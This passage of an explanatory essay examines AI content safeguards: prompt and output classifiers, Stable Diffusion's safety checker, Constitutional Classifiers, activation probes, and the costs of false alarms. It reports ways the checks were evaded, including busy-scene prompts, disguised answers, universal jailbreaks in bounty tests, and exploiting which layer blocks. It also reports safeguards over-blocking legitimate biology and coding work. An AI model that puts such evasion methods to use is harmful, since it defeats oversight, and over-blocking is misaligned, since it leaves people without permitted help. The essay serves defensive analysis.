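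Despite these limits, a prompt check can catch requests that other safeguards miss. In Karne's tests, even with the guards set to flag only 1% of ordinary prompts, the best one stopped 191 of the 344 requests that had got past the model's refusals through softer wording. In the instant version of Images 2.0, the prompt check caught 60 forbidden pictures that the picture check had missed.

An imperfect check can also decide which requests need closer review. In Anthropic's system, a first stage that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. The first stage can then flag more traffic without annoying users, and the whole system adds only about 1% to the compute used. A prompt check could similarly select requests for a language model that is too slow to read every one.

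A check that catches only some harmful requests is most useful against tasks that take many requests. If it caught half of them, independently of one another, a user who needed ten would have about a one in 1,000 chance of getting them all through unnoticed. The real chance is higher because a disguise that works once will often work again. Flagging a request also helps only if the service acts on the flag.

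## What does checking the output add?

An output check can examine what the model produced instead of having to predict it from the prompt, so it can catch harm that the prompt gave no sign of, such as the suggestive pictures that early versions of DALL·E 3 generated from innocent requests. The drawback is that the service has already used computing power on a picture or answer that it may throw away.

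### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

The first public release of Stable Diffusion came with an output classifier that compared each finished picture with a short list of forbidden subjects. The developers published the classifier's code without explaining it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how the classifier operated.

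The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The embedding of the word "nudity" is therefore close to the embeddings of nude pictures. The checker stores the embeddings of 17 words or phrases. It computes the embedding v of each new picture and blacks the picture out if, for any stored embedding cᵢ,

cos(v, cᵢ) > τᵢ

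Here cos is the cosine similarity, as in circuit breaking, and τᵢ is the threshold for that concept. The checker also compares the picture with three "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to one of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds, so a weaker resemblance is enough to block it.

The developers published only the embeddings, and said they had withheld the words to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by computing embeddings for a long list of candidates and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts described children.

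The checker let through gory pictures, including some of children, because the list had no entry for violence. It also missed some of the sexual pictures it was meant to catch. An embedding summarises a whole picture, so explicit content has less effect on it when the scene contains many other things. One prompt for a busy scene got explicit pictures past the checker about half the time.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures, including eight of 15 that showed Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. It blocked none when the researchers replaced his name in the prompt with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz" or "a man". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump close to one of the sexual concepts.

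Rando and colleagues proposed documenting such filters openly and checking the parts of a picture separately. But they thought carefully selecting the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. Stability AI tried stricter selection the following month with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

### Checks in hosted image services

In its image services, OpenAI checks each finished picture with a language model that can interpret pictures and reason about a written policy. For its video generator, Sora 2, OpenAI also runs video frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions through safety models.

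OpenAI's test of the two checks on Images 2.0 gives a direct estimate of what the picture check adds. The table shows how many cases were missed, calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Version | Forbidden pictures | Missed by the prompt check | Missed by the picture check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 685 | 156 (22.8%) | 87 (12.7%) | 27 (3.9%) |
| Thinking | 464 | 242 (52.2%) | 107 (23.1%) | 58 (12.5%) |

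In the instant version, the picture check caught 83% of the forbidden pictures that the prompt check had missed. In the thinking version it caught 76%.

These figures may be too favourable. An automated grader decided which pictures broke the rules, based on the consensus of ten judgements. If the grader and the picture check both mistake a harmful picture for a harmless one, that picture does not count as a miss. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate for the picture check.

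Results for Images 2.5 suggest that some harms are much easier to recognise than others. Among prompts that did not lead to a safe picture, the safeguards as a whole blocked 99% of the sexual ones but only 78% of those about crime and other wrongdoing. Nudity is usually obvious, but whether a picture would help a criminal may depend on small details. Across all categories, the better of the two Images 2.5 models showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, but OpenAI says the difference was not statistically significant. The company has since published a system card for Images 2.6, according to its *Deployment safety* page.

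Pictures can also contain dangerous instructions. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI asked it for material such as infographics that could help a novice make biological toxins. A bioweapons expert judged that a few of the results were accurate enough that they could help. A text-only classifier could not detect instructions drawn in a picture, so OpenAI adapted its biology policy for images and applied it to everything that enters or leaves the generator. On 772 test images, the check was about as accurate as OpenAI's equivalent for text.

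### A written constitution

An image service can hold back a picture until the check has finished. But chatbot users expect to read an answer as the model writes it, so a check on text has to assess unfinished answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this. It combines a prompt classifier with an output classifier and is meant to stop universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

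The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the list of permitted subjects, the classifiers would block many more harmless conversations.

Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training examples. A language model without refusal training writes questions on all the forbidden and permitted subjects in the constitution, then answers them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Programs produce variants of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or rewriting it in the style of a known jailbreak, and a language model invents further attacks. The researchers also add harmless material from contractors. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution and generate new examples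 without collecting real ones.

The output classifier is itself a fine-tuned language model. After each token t of an answer, it estimates

pₜ = P(the complete answer is harmful | the first t tokens)

and the service stops the answer as soon as pₜ passes a threshold. The user has then seen only the beginning.

A decision to stop is final, so a single high score matters even if later scores are low. Training therefore gradually replaces pₜ with the highest score so far in the answer. By the end of training, scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for three tokens become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. Using the highest score from the start of training could make it unstable, because only one token in each answer would then affect the weight updates.

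### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a bounty programme. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 participated actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that produced answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and perhaps over 7,000. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports reached that level of detail on more than six questions.

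However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. That rate is too high for a working product, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable system would resist the same attacks.

Sharma and colleagues also added safeguards one at a time and measured how often a random sample of the red-teamers' prompts succeeded with each addition.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
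| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, prompt classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. The prompt classifier stopped far more in total, but it ran earlier, and the output classifier might have caught many of the same attacks. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers.

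Sharma and colleagues argue that partial protection could still block most of the help a model gives with long projects. The most successful red-teamer, counting all their reports, got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project had ten steps, each with an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, and someone with relevant training might manage with partial answers.

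The researchers then built more practical classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. They fine-tuned a smaller model, expanded the list of permitted subjects and adjusted the thresholds. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers running. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant.

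The 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the 0.38-point increase therefore come from tests of different systems. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. The challenge had eight questions, and 339 people got past at least one. Anthropic estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

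The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants could see at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could update them and investigate accounts that kept triggering them. Even so, the classifiers only delayed the best attackers, and a real group could spend much longer than a week.

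Software errors can also defeat a good classifier. One report in the bounty programme looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a fault that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

### Checking the question and answer together

The attacks that scattered a harmful question through computer code exposed one weakness of the first version. Testers also got the model to disguise its answer to look harmless to an output classifier that was not given the question.

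Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer together with the prompt, in batches, as the model writes. An answer about food flavourings may look harmless alone, but less so after a prompt that makes "flavouring" a code word. The researchers did not have to train anything new, because their existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

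After the change, the system needed about 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to process the answers as well. To reduce the compute needed, the researchers built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and a larger, more accurate one decides on those it flags.

If running the larger classifier on an exchange takes 1 unit of compute, running the small one takes about a third of a unit. The small classifier passes roughly 10% of exchanges to the larger one, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut compute to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier used. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it has to process every exchange.

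### Linear probes

A probe is cheaper still because it reuses the activations that the chatbot has already computed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the list of activations for token t, w is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. The second line turns the score zₜ into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%.

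*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The newer probes use activations from all layers instead of a selection, which made them more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

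A probe can react strongly to a single harmless word. During training, the researchers therefore average the score over the last M = 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −4. Without smoothing, the probe would give a probability of harm above 99.9% at that token. Averaging the 16 scores gives −3.25, or a probability of about 4%. Harmful passages usually produce high scores over many tokens, so smoothing removes isolated spikes without hiding those passages. The live service uses a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

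Training has another difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those sentences a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to

e^(z̄ₜ/τ)

where they set τ to 1. If the smoothed scores at three points are −3, −3 and 2, the last point gets about 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, and training corrects it strongly.

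The probe missed around 1.4% of the attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It performed nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers. But the probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

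In the final system, the probe screens all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's flag. The whole system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

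### How strong is the evidence?

The table compares the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The fourth column shows how many serious vulnerabilities testers would have found if each system had been as weak as the old pair of classifiers.

| System | Cost, with the old pair at 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Expected at the old rate | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 13 | 0.073% |
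| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 4.2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 10.6 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 3.7 | 0.050% |

Testers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at about half the rate they did in the old pair of classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as substantially more robust. But the comparison is based on very few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier had been no better, and each query had the same small chance of success, testers would have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about one time in five.

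Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, where the old rate would have produced about 19. This is stronger evidence because a difference of that size is less likely to be due to luck. However, the tests were not identical. The systems guarded different models, and for the last two the researchers replaced half the questions and changed the rewards. They also gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria, which should have made attacks easier to develop.

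The final system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. The testing revealed one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no tester got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The cascade without the probe passed the same test, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks in it. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how those experts fared against the final system.

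The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the final system's rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% for the researchers' own version of the old pair of classifiers. It is also slightly higher than the rates for the two systems immediately before it. The clearest benefit of adding the probe is therefore that it reduces computation.

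### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into its public chatbot. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes score only the user's input, so they are a form of prompt check, but they work on the same principle as Anthropic's.

The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short request within a large amount of code hardly affects the result. If ten tokens score 10 and 99,990 score −1, the average is about −1. Google solved this by computing a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and using the highest, which would be 10 in this example.

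A longer prompt contains more runs of tokens, and each run is another chance of a false alarm. One design that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model that Kramár and colleagues instructed to classify the same prompts.

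| Test | Simple average | Highest run of ten tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

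The better probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash overall at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. This comparison depends mainly on false alarms, because the researchers weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but with a different rule from Anthropic's. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low, and runs the language model only when the score is in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The margins of error were wide, so the ranking is uncertain, but the cascade clearly saves money, with one version costing about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

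Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. Google's results only partly support this. Google's better probe caught more of the known jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed twice as many of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Anthropic's probe might do better, since it draws on all layers and keeps scoring the exchange while the model answers. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and suggest combining probes with measures aimed at users.

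## What do false alarms cost, and who pays?

On a public service, harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so most of the people a check stops may have done nothing wrong, even if the check is very accurate.

### A million exchanges

Suppose that 10 of every million exchanges with a chatbot are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It blocks 9 or 10 harmful exchanges and 0.0005 × 999,990, or about 500, legitimate ones. The probability that a flagged exchange is harmful is

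P(harmful | flagged) = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is its false-positive rate. In this example the probability is 1.9%.

| False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges blocked | Legitimate exchanges blocked | Legitimate exchanges blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 53 |
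| 0.38% | 9.5 | 3,800 | 400 |

The two rates are the shares of traffic that Anthropic's newer and older classifiers refused, but the 10 harmful exchanges and the 95% are invented for illustration. The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. With 1,000 of them in every million exchanges, the first classifier would block 950 harmful exchanges and 500 legitimate ones, so most of what it blocked would be harmful.

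Catching the last few harmful exchanges can mean blocking many more legitimate ones. Suppose lowering the classifier's threshold raises the catch rate from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38%. The classifier now stops 0.4 more harmful exchanges per million and blocks 3,300 more legitimate ones, or 8,250 for each extra harmful one. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, users lose nearly 700 hours for each extra harmful exchange stopped. Many people would accept this to interrupt work on a biological weapon, but few would accept it to prevent an insulting poem.

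False alarms also affect some users much more than others. If 1% of exchanges concern biology and all 500 false alarms occur there, the classifier blocks 5% of legitimate biology exchanges. A biologist who sends 40 requests a day would have two of them blocked, while most other users would never notice the classifier.

### The safety margin

Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. Anthropic divides requests into four groups in its explanation of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers.

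| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's system, with permission, to test it | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging or installing security updates | Allow, though the margin catches some |

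A wide margin blocks any request that doesn't look clearly safe. Attackers must then disguise their requests more thoroughly, but honest users with unusual requests get blocked too. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

False alarms can hurt a model's performance on tasks outside the area its safeguards are meant to cover. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so a difference in their test scores shows the effect of the safeguards around them. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, because its cybersecurity safeguards reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

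Published false-positive rates may leave out some people whose legitimate requests are blocked. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on something outside the classifier's intended scope. A professional testing a client's defences has a legitimate request, but Anthropic intends to block it, so the block doesn't count as a false positive.

### Biology on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. Its classifiers had previously covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, its most advanced models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

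When a classifier flagged a request, the service fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, but that average is weak evidence of how often biologists encountered it.

Anthropic expected many false positives and chose to accept them, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In effect, people who asked about biology lost access so that everyone else could have the model sooner.

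A precise classifier is hard to build because medicine and weapons research can involve the same steps. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In August 2026 it reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Users could now get more help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors with clinical tasks.

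The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with some requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish the share of harmful requests that either version missed. This makes the 85% hard to interpret. A classifier can produce fewer false alarms because it has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the developer has made it more lenient. The rewritten constitution and new training examples suggest the first explanation, but only the miss rates for both versions could rule out the second.

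### What Fable 5.1 and 5.2 added

Fable 5.1 launched in September with the same biology safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the underlying model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological weapon, but kept the restrictions on dual-use research because the model was so capable in biology. Anthropic also chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity again. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

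The tests behind these decisions also suggest what legitimate biologists lose to false alarms. In one exercise, biologists worked with specialists in language models to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Biology experts who tested the model's usefulness for weapons gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, which a vaccine researcher would also want.

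When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it again decided that the higher threshold for biological risk had not been reached, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes an exercise from the system card in which graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce teams' work without AI. They estimated 15 working days for work done with Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. The difference of nearly seven working days is a rough measure of what a biologist might lose by being limited to an Opus model, but it depends on the graders' guesses, and none of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

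### Benchmarks for needless refusals

Developers measure needless refusals with over-refusal benchmarks, sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 of them, including a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% outright. In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues made the 80,000 requests in OR-Bench by rewriting harmful requests until they were harmless. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

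This trade-off seems to have largely disappeared in current models on sensitive everyday topics. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and describes Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

But these results describe the model's own behavior. Fable 5 did well on them while its classifier was blocking almost all biology. A developer who reports only the model's refusals can therefore leave out most of the false alarms users experience. The benchmark has to run on the complete service, with every classifier switched on, and a separate result for each subject would show who is affected.

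A benchmark of harmless requests cannot settle the dual-use cases. People generally agree that a chatbot should explain how to stop a computer program, but whether it should help an unidentified user modify a virus for gene therapy is a policy decision.

### Art, medicine and LGBTQ subjects

Image services face similar problems with nudity. A painting, a diagram of a breast examination and a pornographic photograph may all show the same body parts, so a detector that responds mainly to bare skin will confuse them.

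Piera Riccio and colleagues tested three nudity detectors on works of art in 2024. They found that errors depended on the gender of the person shown and the style of the work, and that detectors did worse when they had only the picture. Knowing the title or context helps detectors, as it helps human moderators. Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 reported that its data filter had similar trouble with classical paintings.

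The best evidence on LGBTQ subjects comes from training data. In 2024, Rachel Hong and colleagues examined a filter that keeps web images whose captions match them well. It removed data associated with LGBTQ people, who were already underrepresented, at a higher rate than average. The filter was meant to improve quality, but safety filters could easily have the same bias. Words such as "lesbian" often appear in captions of pornography on the web, and a classifier trained on such captions may learn to treat those words themselves as sexual.

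There is much less evidence on finished image services, especially for medical pictures. OpenAI's figure for how often GPT-4o's image generator refuses acceptable requests is an overall rate, so we can't tell from it whether nurses, painters or gay couples are refused disproportionately often.

### Blocking a request and removing an ability

The size of a mistake depends on where the safeguard sits.

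| Layer | What a legitimate user loses | Who is affected | What the user can try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One answer or picture | People with similar requests | Rewording, reporting the error, applying for verified access |
| Refusal training | One answer, or part of it | People with similar requests | Explaining the purpose, rewording |
| Data removal or unlearning | Knowledge of a subject | Everyone who uses the model | Supplying documents, using another model |
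| Concept erasure | A subject and often similar ones | Everyone who uses the model | Using another model |

A classifier's mistakes are usually easier to correct. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier within about two months without having to retrain Fable. It can also switch a classifier off for a hospital or a university. If the developer had removed virology from the training data, a verified virologist would need a different model.

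Users can also tell when a classifier has blocked something, if the service discloses it, but they can easily miss the gaps left by data removal and erasure.

On the other hand, removing a subject from the training data affects only people who need that subject. An accountant won't notice that a model was trained without virology. A classifier checks every request, so it can also interrupt people whose work has nothing to do with the forbidden subject, as happened on Terminal-Bench. Data removal may therefore disrupt legitimate users less when a subject is narrow and few people need it. For subjects with many legitimate users, such as medicine and software security, a classifier that makes exceptions is usually less disruptive.

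### Fallback

A false alarm does less damage if the system falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much to the user as the stronger model's, 500 fallbacks do as much damage as 100 refusals. The developer can therefore use a wider safety margin.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens in its apps when a classifier blocks a request. The service reruns the request on an Opus model, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer. The rest of the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back, in which case the original request may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so something the user didn't type can cause a switch.

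Businesses that build on the API get a plain refusal unless they set up their own fallback to another model. Automatic switching causes a different problem for testers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

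Users may also have to pay for a false alarm. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for some requests that its classifiers blocked before the model produced any output, including those blocked by the biology classifier. It said the charge was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards and applied only in categories where false positives were rarest. It did not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity. Charging discourages people from probing a classifier thousands of times, but a student whose innocent question about viruses is blocked may also have to pay.

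Falling back to a weaker model is safe only if that model is safe too. By August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with the stronger Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. Such an upgrade gives legitimate users better answers after a false alarm, but it also gives better answers to attackers whose requests are flagged. paddo notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Fallback did keep the stronger model's help from those attackers, but the developer still has to protect both models.

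### Verified access

A fallback answer is little use to a scientist who needs the stronger model. Developers can instead verify the scientist's identity and relax the safeguards. Relaxing them also makes statistical sense. If harmful requests are ten times rarer among verified biologists than among the public, a classifier with the same error rates for both groups would block ten times as many legitimate requests from the biologists for each harmful one it stopped.

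Anthropic has gradually opened this route. In August 2026, it still limited most biologists and chemists to Opus models but had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government. Organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a recently expanded Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar programme for security teams, which also covers several other models.

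This can involve a lot of work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks an organisation to prove its identity and show that the research fits its mission. The organisation must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund, and the organisation must cover third parties' claims if someone breaks the terms.

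A large drug company can easily meet these conditions, but a doctoral student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory without a legal department may not. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, but offers special access only to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. Verified access therefore removes most of the burden for established institutions but not for other researchers. It also gives a private company considerable power over who can do advanced research.

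Vetting also has security limits. A criminal can steal a verified account, and a trusted scientist can turn out to be malicious. Such a scientist may be more dangerous than an ordinary user, because they have the training to use the model's help and face fewer safeguards. OpenAI's rules about staff misuse address this risk, but the customer has to enforce them. Logging what verified users do and keeping classifiers in place for the most dangerous requests would limit the damage.

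### Appeals

Someone who cannot get verified access can at least report a mistake. Anthropic's apps have a feedback button, and the company uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. But the user gets no ruling on the blocked request, as they would from an appeal. An appeal reviewed by a person might take days, and by then most people will have reworded the question or gone to another model. Attackers could also submit appeals to learn where the boundary lies.

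Appeals are more useful when the same work keeps getting blocked or when the developer has suspended an account. A reviewer can then look at the person's job and history, which aren't visible in a single prompt. Reports about one-off requests are mainly useful in aggregate. If many nurses report the same kind of mistake, the developer can add examples of it to the training data and help people who never complained.

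None of this works if users don't know that a safeguard has acted. Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's limits on requests about developing advanced language models, so a researcher who got a worse answer couldn't tell why. After criticism from AI researchers, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

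## Do several layers together stop what one layer misses?

A hosted service can combine refusal training, a prompt check, an output check and account monitoring, so that an attack has to get past all of them. How much each extra layer helps depends on whether it catches attacks that the others miss, which testing one layer at a time can't show.

### The arithmetic of stacked layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

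0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. But an attack that has fooled one layer is often well disguised, which makes it more likely to fool the next. The rule that allows for this is

P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed) × P(third misses | first and second missed)

where the vertical bar means "given that". If the second and third layers each miss 80% of what reaches them, the result is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, or 6.4%. An attacker would then need about 16 attempts on average, instead of 1,000.

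Each layer could still miss 10% of attacks when tested alone. A developer who measured the layers separately and multiplied their miss rates would underestimate the share of attacks that gets past all of them by a factor of 64.

Adding layers can also increase false alarms. If three layers each block 1% of legitimate requests, together they block about 3% when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 1% when they all block the same requests. Layers that work differently therefore stop more attacks but also inconvenience more people. A service can reduce false alarms by letting a second layer overrule the first, as Anthropic's cascades do, but then an attack only has to get past one of the two.

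### Why layers fail together

Layers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same attacks. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked prompts and outputs separately, but both were trained on examples that a language model generated from the same constitution. If those examples leave out a way of disguising harmful content, neither classifier is trained to recognise it.

Layers with different training data can still miss the same requests. In Karne's tests, the four guard models, like the chatbot, relied on blunt wording as a sign of harm. As a result, all four did worse on the indirect requests that the chatbot had answered than on indirect requests in general. The drop was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy.

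Layers can also protect less when attackers learn which one blocked them. If three independent layers each let through one in ten variations of an attack, an attacker who learns only that a request failed needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the service reveals which layer blocked the request, and the attacker can keep whatever got past the earlier ones, about 10 attempts per layer may be enough, or 30 in total. A developer can make this harder by suspending accounts that keep triggering blocks and by giving the same message whichever layer acts. That message can still tell users that a safeguard stopped their request.

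Attacks built layer by layer have defeated stacked filters. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

Layers should miss fewer of the same cases when they use different information, such as the prompt, the model's activations, the finished answer and the account's history. For example, Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. OpenAI expanded its safeguards for GPT-5.6 with classifiers that read activations, and for GPT-6 Astra it made the safeguards better at using context from several conversations.

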